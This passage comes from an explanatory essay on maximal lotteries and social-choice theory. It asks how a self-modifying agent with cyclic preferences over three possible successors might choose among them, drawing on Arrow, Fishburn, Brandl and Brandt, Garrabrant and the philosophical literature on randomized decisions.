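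A much milder dislike has the same effect. Suppose the agent averages its strengths as before, but subtracts a small amount k when it compares a genuine lottery with a sure option. Because any lottery p ties with itself, before the subtraction it must tie with or lose to at least one sure option in its support. Subtracting k makes that result a loss, however small k is. k could even shrink to zero as the lottery approaches certainty, which would make the preferences continuous but not convex.

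In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery only ties with the sure options. If the agent dislikes lotteries as such, even slightly, it will prefer the sure options to the lottery, and whatever it chooses, there will once more be another option it prefers.

### Preferring the lottery more likely to give the better option

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem about combining several people's preferences into one. Pareto optimality requires the combined preferences to respect unanimous ones, and independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the combined preference among some options to depend only on the individual preferences among those options. If there are at least three options and the combined preferences must be transitive, the only rules that satisfy both conditions make one person a dictator. The theorem also applies to a single agent that combines several criteria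 or the views of several internal parties.

Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and let the options include lotteries. They require individual and combined preferences to be continuous, convex and symmetric, and the rule to treat all parties alike. The range of possible preferences must also be varied enough. For example, it must not favour any option, and it must include the reverse of every preference relation in it. They prove that, with at least four options, a rule can meet Arrow's conditions only if every party prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better option. This means each party's strength of preference, φ(x,y), must be 1, 0 or −1.

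Independence of irrelevant alternatives leads to this result because it rules out taking account of how strong preferences are. Suppose two parties add up their utilities, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first party gives three options utilities 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first party now raises the second option from 0 to 1/2, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3. Neither party has changed which of those two options it prefers, but the first party is no longer indifferent between the second option and the third.

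Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least five options, Arrow's conditions require the combined φ to be a weighted sum of the parties' individual φs, with positive weights. If the rule treats the parties alike, the weights are equal, and φ(x,y) is proportional to the number of parties that prefer x minus the number that prefer y. The undefeated lotteries are then the maximal lotteries. Arrow's conditions normally produce a dictator, and Arrow mentioned in 1951 that allowing probability distributions as options might resolve the paradox.

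The agent that weighs speed, reliability and economy at 4/12, 3/12 and 5/12 follows this rule with unequal weights. The theorem needs more than three options to prove that the agent must follow the rule, but the three successors may belong to a larger set of options that are not all available at once.

For a single party, the rule has an awkward consequence. Suppose a party ranks a above b above c, and thinks that b is nearly as good as a and that c is a disaster. It must still prefer a lottery with a 51% chance of a and a 49% chance of c to getting b for certain. The rule can also create cycles where the sure options have none. Brandl and Brandt give an example with four options ranked a, b, c, d from best to worst:

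| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery q | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| Lottery r | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

Lottery p beats q by 1/5, q beats r by 1/25, and r beats p by 1/5. Brandl and Brandt cite an experimental study by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that found significant evidence that people compare lotteries this way. That makes the rule realistic, but it does not resolve the case with the disaster. An agent whose parties care about how bad c is must give up one of the theorem's conditions, though it can still satisfy Fishburn's axioms with other strengths.

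### Letting the parties vote on whole lotteries

Another natural way to combine the parties' views is for each party to vote for whichever of two whole lotteries gives it the higher expected utility, and for the agent to follow the majority. Suppose an agent has three parties, and each values one successor at 1 and the others at 0. A lottery can be written as the percentages it gives to a, b and c.

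- 50/50/0 loses to 0/60/40, which the parties for b and c both prefer.
- 0/60/40 loses to 50/0/50, which the parties for a and c both prefer.
- 50/0/50 loses to 60/40/0, which the parties for a and b both prefer.

This never ends, because any lottery gives some successor a positive probability, and two of the three parties would prefer to share that probability between the other two successors. The sure options all tie here, so a cycle among them is not the cause.

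Convexity fails again. The lotteries 50/50/0, 0/50/50 and 50/0/50 each beat the equal-chance lottery by two votes to one, but an even mixture of the three is the equal-chance lottery itself.

Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, proved that if voters compare lotteries by expected utility and the majority decides, then whenever no sure option is undefeated, no lottery is undefeated either. The agent that ranks its successors by speed, reliability and economy, with one vote for each criterion, illustrates the proof. Suppose it starts with an equal chance of each successor. Speed and reliability both favour b over c, so they vote to move c's probability to b, whatever their exact utilities are. Speed and economy both favour a over b, so they vote to replace the resulting lottery with a for certain, which in turn loses to c.

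The same agent has a maximal lottery if it compares lotteries by averaging. Averaging differs from Zeckhauser's procedure only in when the criteria vote. The agent first draws a successor from each lottery, and the criteria then vote on that pair instead of voting on the lotteries before the draw.

A lottery can also beat a sure option that beats every other sure option. In Zeckhauser's example, a club of 101 members has fifty football fans, fifty ballet fans and one lover of musical comedy. Both large groups dislike the musical only slightly less than the other group's favourite. The musical beats football and ballet by 51 votes to 50, but loses by 100 to 1 to a coin toss between them. The coin toss loses to whichever of football and ballet the lover of musicals prefers, and that option loses to the musical. This does not happen if enough members regard the musical as a good compromise.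 With one member of each kind and utilities from 0 to 100, no lottery beats the musical if the football fan and the ballet fan give it values that add up to more than 100. If the values are 70 and 60, for example, the football fan would give up the musical only for more than a 70% chance of football, and the ballet fan only for more than a 60% chance of ballet, and no lottery can offer both.

### Lotteries over lotteries

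Voting on drawn options also has a serious drawback. Suppose each of the three parties values its own successor at 1 and the other parties' successors at 0, and all three value a fourth possible successor, d, at 0.2. In a pairwise vote d beats a, b and c by two to one, so the maximal lottery chooses d for certain. But an equal chance of a, b or c gives every party an expected utility of 1/3, so all three would prefer that lottery to d.

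Scott Garrabrant has proposed a method that tries to respect such preferences and still produce an undefeated choice. The agent chooses a lottery over lotteries, which Garrabrant calls a lottery-lottery. To compare two lottery-lotteries, the agent draws one ordinary lottery from each, and every party votes for the one that gives it the higher expected utility. A lottery-lottery is maximal if, averaged over the draws, it gets at least as many votes as any rival it is compared with.

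Whether a maximal lottery-lottery always exists is an open question. Garrabrant (2022), in *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, conjectures that it does and proves it when the agent may draw only from a finite set of lotteries, such as all lotteries whose probabilities are whole percentages. The proof treats each permitted lottery as an option and uses the same symmetric game as for ordinary maximal lotteries. Garrabrant points out that the finite case is enough for practical use. It is also enough for an agent that runs on a computer and can set probabilities only to a fixed number of digits.

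The proof does not extend to all lotteries because there are infinitely many of them, and games with infinitely many options need not have a solution. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, neither has a best strategy. Compactness would rule out this kind of failure if the payoffs were continuous, but a small change in a lottery can change a vote abruptly. A party that cares only about b will vote for a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of b over the certainty of c, but becomes indifferent if that chance falls to zero.

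A maximal lottery-lottery does exist in the simple case where three parties each want a different successor. Garrabrant observes that finding one is like solving a Colonel Blotto game, in which two officers divide their forces among several battlefields and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Here the parties are the battlefields and the probabilities are the forces. One solution is to pick t uniformly at random between 0 and 1/3 and toss a coin. On heads, successors a, b and c get probabilities t, t + 1/3 and 2/3 − 2t, and on tails a and b trade places. Each successor's probability is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3. If a rival lottery gives a successor probability x, it wins the vote of that successor's party at most 3x/2 of the time. The three values of x add up to 1, so the rival wins at most 1.5 of the three votes on average and can do no better than tie.

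This lottery over lotteries gives each successor an overall probability of 1/3. But the agent prefers the 50/50/0 lottery to a single lottery with equal chances. The agent must therefore treat a lottery over lotteries as different from a single lottery with the same overall probabilities, which many theories of choice do not allow.

For less regular cases, Garrabrant has only numerical evidence. With three candidates and three voters, a calculation on one grid of permitted lotteries gave the candidates overall probabilities of 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323, and another grid gave 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320. This agreement suggests that the probabilities converge as the grid becomes finer, but a single example is weak evidence. The distributions on the triangle were intricate, and Garrabrant suspects that in the limit they are fractals, which would make a simple formula unlikely.

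Readers have suggested several proofs in the comments on Garrabrant's post. One withdrew an argument after finding that a sequence of good lottery-lotteries can have a bad limit. Another proved existence under a weaker definition, which requires a candidate whom every voter likes best to win only half the time. A third showed that a slightly weaker statement follows from another unproved conjecture. As of June 2026, the comments contained no accepted proof.

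A later proposal, described as proving that maximal lottery-lotteries exist, changes how the votes count. It compares lotteries by the geometric mean of the voters' utilities. This mean varies continuously, so the jumps disappear. The result is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide gains by maximising the product of everyone's utilities. For the three parties, it gives each successor probability 1/3. Unlike Garrabrant's method, this one does not always let a majority that agrees on a favourite secure it, so the proposal does not settle the conjecture.

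## How far the lottery is a single determinate answer

An agent with a maximal lottery might still lack a single answer, for three reasons. The same comparison strengths might allow several maximal lotteries. The agent's preferences might not determine those strengths. And the lottery might change when the agent thinks of another possible successor.

### When there is exactly one maximal lottery

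An agent has either one maximal lottery or infinitely many, because every mixture of two maximal lotteries is also maximal. The simplest example of having infinitely many, which Dutta and Laslier mention in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, is a pair of options that tie. Every lottery over the two is then maximal.

If an agent has several maximal lotteries, it is indifferent between them, so its preferences among them are not cyclic. When p and q are both maximal, neither φ(p,q) nor φ(q,p) is negative. Since one is minus the other, both are zero.

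The maximal lottery is unique if the agent records only the direction of each preference and no two options tie, so that every strength is 1 or −1. Fisher and Ryan proved this in 1992, as did Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton independently in 1993. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) gives an elementary proof that relies only on whether numbers are odd or even. Let p be a maximal lottery and let T be the set of options that tie with p, including every option in the support of p.

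1. For each option y in T, p is as likely to draw something that beats y as something that loses to y. Hence p(y) plus twice the probability of drawing something that beats y equals 1.
2. These equations have odd coefficients on the diagonal and even ones elsewhere. Their determinant is therefore odd, so it cannot be zero, and the equations have exactly one solution, which consists of fractions.
3. Write the probabilities as whole-number shares of a total N, with no common factor. By step 1, each share is odd if N is odd and even if N is even. They cannot all be even, so they are all odd, and none of them is zero.
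4. A second maximal lottery would have to tie with p. It could then use only options in T, and it would have to tie with all of them. It would satisfy the same equations, so it would be p.

Since the odd shares add up to an odd total, the support contains an odd number of options.

Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, extended the result to strengths that are any odd whole numbers. This covers an agent that weighs an odd number of criteria equally, if no criterion ties two successors, because the number of criteria favouring one successor minus the number favouring the other is then always odd. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The running example has strengths in the ratio 3 to 1 to 2, which includes an even number, but a cycle of three always has a single maximal lottery.

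With four criteria the answer can fail to be unique. Suppose they rank four successors in the orders abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. The agent prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a, by three criteria to one each time, while a ties with c and b ties with d. A lottery p is maximal if it meets four conditions:

- Against a: p(d) ≥ p(b)
- Against b: p(a) ≥ p(c)
- Against c: p(b) ≥ p(d)
- Against d: p(c) ≥ p(a)

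Together, the conditions require only that a and c have equal probability and that b and d have equal probability. "Half a, half c" and "half b, half d" are therefore both maximal, as is every mixture of the two. The agent is indifferent between these two lotteries even though they have no option in common. If it adds a fifth criterion with the order abcd, the margins become odd and only one maximal lottery remains, with probability 3/5 for a and 1/5 each for c and d.

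There can be more than one maximal lottery even when no two options tie. Suppose a beats b with strength 2, while a beats c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a, each with strength 1. A lottery that gives a, c and d probability 1/3 each is maximal, but so is one that gives a and b probability 1/4 each and d probability 1/2. If a's strength against b were even slightly more or less than 2, there would be only one maximal lottery.

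Uniqueness fails only when there is a coincidence of this kind. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl 2016) shows that when there are several maximal lotteries, at least one of them exactly ties with an option outside its support. The strengths must then satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero if they come from a continuous distribution. In this sense almost every φ has a single maximal lottery. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (Zhou 2026) studies zero-sum games with independent random payoffs, which need not be continuous or symmetric between the players. The probability that such a game has more than one optimal strategy falls exponentially as the number of options grows.

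These results are less reassuring for an agent that counts a few criteria, because its preference strengths take few values, so exact ties are common. Near a tie, the answer is unique but unstable. In the cycle of four, let the strengths around the cycle be 1, and suppose the agent also prefers a to c and b to d, both by 0.01. The only maximal lottery gives b and d just under 1/2 each and a about 1/200. If the agent instead prefers d to b by 0.01, then a and c get just under 1/2 each and d gets about 1/200. Zhou gives a milder example, in which two tied options can share the probability in any ratio from 1:2 to 2:1, but the slightest preference for one makes it exactly twice as likely as the other.

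An agent that slightly misjudges how strong its preferences are could therefore choose a very different lottery from the one its true strengths support, but it would not lose much by its own standards. If each strength is wrong by at most 0.01, a lottery that is maximal for the measured strengths can lose to another lottery by at most 0.01 under the true strengths.

### Where the strengths come from

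When an agent's preferences form a cycle over three possible successors, the directions of those preferences establish only that the lottery gives each successor a positive probability. By the formula for three options, the probabilities of a, b and c are proportional to the strengths of b over c, c over a, and a over b. Any three positive probabilities are therefore correct for an agent with this cycle whose strengths are in the same ratio.

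The strengths have to come from somewhere, and there are at least four candidates:

- The agent can use only the direction of each preference.
- It can count criteria and use the margins.
- It can use the probability of winning a match minus the probability of losing it.
- It can derive the strengths from its preferences over lotteries.

Different choices give different answers. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, use an example with five voters, who can equally be five criteria. Two rank the options abc, two rank them bca and one ranks them cab. Option a beats b by a margin of 1, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1. Fishburn's original definition of maximal lotteries allows any increasing transformation of these margins that treats wins and losses alike, so the table also includes their square roots and their cubes:

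| Strengths | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Square root of the margin | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Cube of the margin | 27/29 | 1/29 | 1/29 |

The steeper the transformation, the closer the probability of a gets to 1.

With more options, the two lotteries may have no option in common. De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000) note this possibility in *Choosing from a weighted tournament*. Six successors are enough for this to happen. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ form one cycle and b₁, b₂ and b₃ another, both with margins of 1. Each a loses by 3 to the b with the same number and beats the other two b's by 1. If only direction counts, each b loses to two of the three a's, so the maximal lottery picks among the a's with equal probability. If margins count, each a's two wins by 1 do not make up for its loss by 3, so the maximal lottery picks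 among the b's with equal probability. All the margins are odd, so both answers are unique. A set of criteria with these margins exists, because a theorem by Debord, cited in that paper, guarantees one whenever the margins are all odd or all even.

Such conflicts seem to be rare. In millions of simulated elections, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker found only a handful where the two supports had no option in common, and the supports were almost always identical. This is largely because in most of the elections one option beat all the others, which by definition is not the case for an agent with a cycle. In a cycle of three, the supports always coincide, but the probabilities can differ greatly.

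An agent that counts criteria has good reason to use margins. Suppose the agent that judges its successors on speed, reliability and economy weighs economy at 49%, speed at 48% and reliability at 3%. Criteria with 97% of the weight then favour a over b, but b still gets probability 1/3 if the lottery uses only the direction of each preference. With margins, b gets 0.04 and c gets 0.94. This result is also odd, because a gets only 0.02, half as much as b.

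Using only the direction of each margin can also produce a lottery that is worse than another by every criterion. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example with nine options and five rankings in which this method assigns each option probability 1/9. Moving the probability of three options to three others gives a lottery that is better by all five rankings, whatever utilities are consistent with them. They prove that using the margins themselves always avoids this problem, and that every other transformation of the margins has it in some case. An agent that relies on its criteria has little reason to accept a lottery when another is better by all of them.

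When the strengths come from matches, the agent must decide how to turn a probability of winning into a strength. It can subtract the probability of losing, or it can take the logarithm of the odds. Dutta and Laslier mention that psychologists often collect judgements as ratios, whose logarithms can serve as strengths, and odds are ratios too. Suppose that a beats b with probability 0.99 and the rest of the running example is unchanged. With subtraction, the lottery chooses a, b and c with probabilities of 17%, 34% and 49%. With logarithms, the probabilities are 10%, 23% and 67%. If a were certain to beat b, its odds would be infinite and the second method would not work. An agent that wants at least an even chance of winning should subtract, because a strength of zero between two lotteries means an even chance only under that method.

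Such an agent must also estimate the probabilities. If b has won 20 of 30 matches against c, the true probability could easily be 0.6 or 0.75 instead of 2/3. In the running example, a's probability in the lottery would be 11% at 0.6 and 23% at 0.75.

If an agent satisfies Fishburn's axioms, its preferences over lotteries already fix the ratios between the strengths, so it does not have to choose a method. But an agent that has only compared sure successors has no such preferences yet. It must either form them or adopt one of the other methods. If it adopts a method for convenience, the probability of each successor depends partly on that convention.

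### When the agent thinks of more successors

A program that can rewrite itself has far more than three possible successors. It can make hundreds of near copies of one successor by changing a parameter or the order of two harmless steps. The number of copies the agent happens to consider should not affect its choice between a, b and c.

Many ways of choosing fail this test. Giving every option an equal chance favours whichever successor has the most copies. Choosing by average performance also fails. In the running example, a and c have the same total strength against the others, 1/3. If the agent adds an exact copy of b, which a beats by 1 and c loses to by 1/3, a's total rises to 4/3 and c's falls to zero, even though neither a nor c has changed.

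Maximal lotteries pass this test. Suppose the agent considers three versions of c, each of which beats a by 2/3 and loses to b by 1/3. Together the three versions get 1/2, the probability that c had alone, while a keeps 1/6 and b keeps 1/3. The versions divide their 1/2 in the proportions given by the maximal lottery over those three alone. If the agent prefers one version to both of the others, that version gets the whole 1/2. If the versions form a cycle with equal strengths, each gets 1/6.

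This holds because an option outside the group faces the same total opposition from the group as it did from c, so its comparison with the lottery does not change. A version of c compares with a and b exactly as c did, and within the group the lottery is undefeated. Thananopavarn proves the same rule for win-or-lose games and illustrates it by replacing one option in rock, paper, scissors with a second game of the same kind. The three options of the inner game get 1/9 each, and the other two original options keep 1/3 each.

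Real variants will seldom compare identically with everything else. If they were exact copies, all maximal lotteries would agree on the probability of each successor outside the group, provided that the original lottery was unique. After a small change in the strengths, any maximal lottery must still be close to one of these. Near copies can therefore shift the probabilities outside the group only slightly, although they may greatly change the split within it.

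Removing an option that the lottery never selects also leaves the lottery maximal, because it only removes a condition that the lottery had to meet. Brandt also lists the rule that comparisons between two such options are irrelevant, so the agent need not work out how strongly it prefers one rejected successor to another. When the agent thinks of a new successor, it can start by comparing it with the current lottery. The lottery is still maximal unless the new successor beats it, in which case the agent has to recalculate.

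The recalculation can bring back successors that the agent had ruled out. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give a set of comparisons that shows this when one option is added last. At first the agent prefers c to both a and b, and b to a, so it chooses c. It then thinks of d, which beats c but loses to a and b. If all the strengths are 1, the maximal lottery now gives b, c and d probability 1/3 each:

| Lottery | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against d |
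|---|---|---|---|---|
| c for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b, c or d, 1/3 each | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of b rises from zero to 1/3, although the agent still prefers c to b as strongly as before. This is because b beats d, which has become the main threat to c. Successor a also beats d, but it loses to both b and c, and its probability stays at zero.

Such dependence is hard to avoid, since the agent would otherwise have to keep choosing c when it prefers d. But it makes the lottery provisional for an agent that cannot list all its possible successors, because one it has overlooked might beat the lottery. Near copies of known successors pose little risk, so the agent would do better to search for new kinds of successor that do well against its current lottery.

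### Axioms that lead only to maximal lotteries

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig turned the behaviour with copies into one of two axioms that single out maximal lotteries. They consider rules that take the share of voters with each ranking and return one or more lotteries. For an agent, the shares can be the weights of its criteria. The axioms are:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of voters both lead to a certain lottery, the combined group also leads to it.
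- Composition-consistency: if some options are next to each other in every ranking, they share the probability that a single one of them would get, and they split it as they would if they were the only options.

A small change in the shares must also never make the rule jump to a lottery far from those it returned before, and any mixture of two acceptable lotteries must be acceptable. A single voter who chooses between two options must get the preferred one. Any shares that lead to several lotteries must be arbitrarily close to shares that lead to only one. Only the rule that returns exactly the maximal lotteries, with margins as strengths, meets all of these requirements. No rule that avoids lotteries satisfies both axioms.

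Composition-consistency restricts a rule even when there are only two options. Suppose a rule assigns probability λ to *a* when two thirds of the criteria favour *a* over *b*. Now let two thirds of the criteria rank three options in the order *abc* and the rest in the order *cba*. Options *b* and *c* are adjacent in both rankings, so the rule must treat them as one option and assign probability λ to *a*. But *a* and *b* are also adjacent in both rankings. Treated as one option, they get probability λ, and *a* gets a fraction λ of that, or λ². The two results must agree, so λ = λ², and λ must be 0 or 1. This excludes any rule that assigns probability 2/3 to an option because two thirds of the criteria favour it.

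Population-consistency is the reason for using margins. When the agent combines two sets of criteria, each new margin is a weighted average of the two old ones, so a lottery that does not lose under either set cannot lose under the combination. This reasoning fails for cubed margins because the cube of an average is not the average of the cubes. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig report that the cubed version satisfies composition-consistency but violates population-consistency when there are at least four options.

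For a single agent, population-consistency is plausible if each criterion contributes independently. If the performance criteria and the safety criteria both support the same lottery, the agent has no obvious reason to reject that lottery when considering all the criteria together. The axiom is less convincing if the criteria interact, for example if reliability matters more for a fast successor than for a slow one. The agent might then have to judge combinations of criteria, because the shares of separate rankings would not contain enough information.

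An agent that accepts independent criteria but finds composition-consistency too strong can use another set of axioms. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, keeps the probabilities of other options unchanged when an option is copied, and accepts any option that does not lose to another. Picking a criterion at random and adopting its favourite satisfies the first two, so only an agent that insists on the third has to prefer the maximal lottery to that simpler method.

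## Whether randomizing counts as a verdict

An agent with cyclic preferences among three successors and settled comparison strengths has exactly one undefeated lottery. Whether this lottery tells the agent what to do is a further question. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. An agent has a verdict when exactly one of its options is undefeated.
2. The agent's options include every lottery over a, b and c.
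3. Exactly one of these lotteries is undefeated.

It follows that the agent has a verdict, which in the running example is to adopt a with probability 1/6, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/2. The third premise is a mathematical result about agents that average their strengths over independent draws. The first two are claims about choice, and the philosophical literature on random decisions gives reasons to question both.

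### Lotteries as options

Decision theorists often assume that agents can randomize freely. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, treats a free randomizing device as enlarging the agent's options from the acts themselves to all probability distributions over them. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, imagines that the agent can take any coin from a drawer of coins with different known biases.

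A lottery is less obviously an option in the same sense as adopting a. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, proposes that a description of an agent's options should contain no information the agent is unsure of. "Run the lottery" meets this condition because the agent can be sure of doing it, but "run the lottery and get c" does not, because the agent can't be sure of getting c. The second premise requires only that "run the lottery" be an option.

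A practical difficulty is that an agent limited to fair coin tosses may be unable to run its maximal lottery. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, point out that a program with a fixed number of fair coin tosses cannot produce a probability of exactly 1/3. With T tosses, every probability is a whole number divided by 2<sup>T</sup>, which also rules out 1/6. An agent with ten tosses can therefore only approximate its maximal lottery. The closest approximation is 171/1024 for a, 341/1024 for b and 512/1024 for c, which loses to choosing c for certain by 1/3072. Since only the exact lottery is undefeated, every lottery this agent can run loses to some other lottery.

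The agent can run the exact lottery if it allows the number of tosses to vary. If the first toss is heads, it adopts c. If the first toss is tails, it tosses twice more. It then adopts a if both tosses are heads, adopts b if there is one head and one tail, and repeats the pair if both are tails. This takes 7/3 tosses on average, but no fixed number is certain to be enough. An agent with a fair die avoids the problem, and for most others a defeat by 1/3072 is too small to matter. The second premise is therefore a mild idealization.

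### A lottery that only ties

A maximal lottery ties with every option in its support, so the agent does not prefer running it to adopting option a outright. Zollman makes the same complaint about mixed equilibria in game theory. Each player randomizes in a way that leaves the others indifferent among the moves they might make, so no player has a positive reason to randomize as the equilibrium requires.

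For an expected utility maximiser, this complaint is decisive. Icard explains why using a value function V, which assigns a number to every lottery. V is convex if a mixture of two lotteries is never worth more than the average of their values, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. Expected utility is convex, so no lottery is worth more than the best option in its support. If a lottery is worth as much as that option, all the options in its support are equally good and the agent might as well adopt any of them, so randomizing is at most a way to break ties.

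An agent with cyclic preferences has no such value function. An expected utility maximiser can infer that any option that ties with an undefeated lottery is also undefeated, but this agent cannot, because successor a ties with the maximal lottery and still loses to c. The agent can therefore reply that a is as good as the lottery when only those two are compared, but that it is choosing from the whole set, in which c beats a and nothing beats the lottery.

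This reply makes the lottery's advantage depend on what else is available. If the only options were the lottery and a, both would be undefeated. If c were added, it would defeat a, but c would itself be undefeated because b, the only successor preferred to it, would be missing. b must also be available for the lottery to be the only undefeated option. An agent with cyclic preferences can hardly object to this, since which successor it should adopt already depends on which others it could have.

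A more serious difficulty is that, because of the ties, the agent never prefers to switch to the lottery. Suppose it plans to adopt a and changes its plan only for something it prefers. It may switch to c, then to b, then back to a, perhaps by way of other lotteries. But it will never switch to the maximal lottery, because in a cycle of three it does not prefer that lottery to anything. If it starts with the lottery, it does not prefer anything else, but it is indifferent between the lottery and a, so it could move to a and start cycling from there. The first premise is therefore a rule for choosing that the agent has to adopt in addition to its pairwise preferences. The rule is sensible, but an agent could reject it without contradicting any of its comparisons.

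Some philosophers have accepted a similar rule in causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) describes a game show with two closed boxes, one of which contains $100. Taking box A also earns $10. The host has put the $100 in the box he predicted the contestant would leave. Whichever box contestants settle on, they come to believe that the $100 is in the other one.

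Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace proposed mixed decisions as a solution to such cases. In one version, the host can foresee only the probabilities that the contestant sets. If the contestant gives box A probability 11/20, the host places the money at random, with probability 9/20 for box A. Each box is then worth $55 on average, so the contestant has no incentive to change the decision. As with the maximal lottery, the decision is stable because the options tie.

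Plommer's main point is that randomizing fails if the host can foresee which box the contestant will end up taking. Each box may still look worth $55 by itself, but a contestant who randomizes will certainly miss the $100. The maximal lottery has the same weakness when an agent compares plans on a single roll of a die. In both cases, randomizing works only if the draw is independent of what it is compared with.

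### When randomizing has a cost

As explained earlier, even a slight dislike of lotteries leaves the agent with no undefeated option. Any other penalty k for randomizing has the same effect. Drawing a random number takes time and energy, and a program with a random step may be slightly longer than one without.

Halpern and Pass found the same effect in rock, paper, scissors. In their version, each player submits a program and receives the usual payoff of 1, 0 or −1, minus a penalty of 1 if the program is deterministic or 2 if it randomizes. The game without penalties has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3, but the game with penalties has none. A player whose program randomizes would do better with the deterministic program that beats the opponent's most likely move. Both programs would therefore have to be deterministic in an equilibrium, but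 then at least one player would want to switch. The result holds for penalties of any size, provided that the penalty is the same for all deterministic programs and larger for randomizing.

The verdict argument therefore fails for an agent with any such cost, but the agent still has some guidance. In the running example, a's worst defeat is by 2/3, b's is by 1 and c's is by 1/3, while the maximal lottery loses by at most k. An agent that chooses the option with the smallest worst defeat will still run the lottery if k is less than 1/3. If k is more than 1/3, it will adopt c, as it would if it gave up its weakest preference. Similarly, Halpern and Pass say that their games always have approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some amount by switching. However, minimizing the worst defeat is a weaker standard than being undefeated, and an agent that adopts it must accept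 one option while preferring another.

The agent might also make randomizing no more burdensome than choosing a successor outright. If it adopts successors through a program that always draws a number, and "a for certain" is just one setting of that program, the maximal lottery is again undefeated. The agent could also use existing randomness. Zollman recounts an analysis of poker by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell in which a player needs to bluff, or bet on a losing card, with a certain probability. Because the deal is already random, the player can do this without tossing a coin by bluffing on some low cards and not on others. An agent could use the last digits of a clock in the same way, but it would have to fix the rule before reading them, because choosing a rule once it knows the digits amounts to naming a successor.

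If the agent gained slightly from randomizing, it would strictly prefer the maximal lottery to a, b and c, and no other lottery would be undefeated. So an arbitrarily small benefit gives the agent a positive reason to run the lottery, while an equally small loss from randomizing leaves it with no undefeated option. This is good evidence that the first premise requires too much precision. An agent that abandoned the lottery over a negligible loss, and then found every successor beaten by at least 1/3, would satisfy the premise exactly but sacrifice what makes it attractive.

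### Picking and choosing

Someone who asks which successor is best may feel that a probability distribution does not answer the question, because it provides a way to select a successor but leaves open which one the agent has reason to favour. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing, which makes this complaint more precise. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition of choosing as taking an alternative when that act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". Picking is what people do when there are no such differences. In an example from Ullmann-Margalit, someone offers you one sweet from a bowl of sweets that all look identical to you. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take one rather than another.

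An agent with cyclic preferences has a strict preference between every two successors, so it cannot justify picking one by saying that they are all the same to it. By the 1977 definition, though, it does choose the maximal lottery, since the strengths of its preferences determine the probabilities and rule out every other lottery. Its preferences do not determine which successor is then drawn. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone treats selection by a formal lottery as different from both picking and choosing, which fits the draw well.

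*Irrationality and Indecision* (Sandmann 2023) explains why this may not satisfy everyone. It interprets cyclic preferences as a form of indecision. In its example, a student named Sophie prefers studying physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She faces only one decision, so nobody can exploit her through a series of trades. But she wants to justify her decision to herself and cannot, because no subject is at least as good as every other, or even meets the weaker standard that no other subject is better.

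Sandmann considers whether Sophie could give each subject an equal chance, and replies that she may refuse because randomizing would mean giving up her demand for a justification. This is a fair criticism of the equal-chance lottery, which loses to both a and c by 1/9 in the running example. It is less convincing against the maximal lottery. The agent considers that lottery at least as good as every other, so it meets even the stricter of Sandmann's two standards. An agent that applies its standard to lotteries therefore does not have to relax that standard to randomize.

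Sandmann also distinguishes making a choice from justifying it. The maximal lottery lets the agent choose a successor, and the agent can justify running the lottery. But there is no justification for choosing c over b. If the agent insists on one, it remains undecided about its successor, and the lottery only lets it act anyway.

People may insist on such a justification most when a decision is important, and few decisions could matter more to an agent than what it will become. Icard quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on "the flip of a coin". But this attitude is easiest to defend when more thought would reveal a best option. Icard advises randomizing when there is no further opportunity to think and the option that currently looks best involves randomizing. An agent meets the first condition if it has to adopt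 a successor by a deadline and still has cyclic preferences after all the thinking it could do, and by the undefeated standard it also meets the second.

Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, argues that an agent whose top options form a cycle can treat them as if they were equally good and pick one arbitrarily. On this view, the agent needs no lottery to choose its successor. The argument relies partly on a principle called property κ. If the agent may choose x from some set, and may choose y when the only other option is x, then it may choose y when y is added to the set. For example, if you would choose economics from all the social sciences, but philosophy over economics, then you may choose philosophy when it is offered alongside all the social sciences.

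With a cycle, property κ permits all three options. The agent may choose a from a and b, and it prefers c to a, so it may choose c from all three. Starting with another pair permits a or b in the same way. These are the successive eliminations described earlier, except that Jitendranath accepts all their results. Property κ also conflicts with the verdict argument. The agent may choose the maximal lottery, and because a ties with the lottery, it may choose a from those two. By property κ, it may then choose a from the full set, so the lottery is no longer the only acceptable option.

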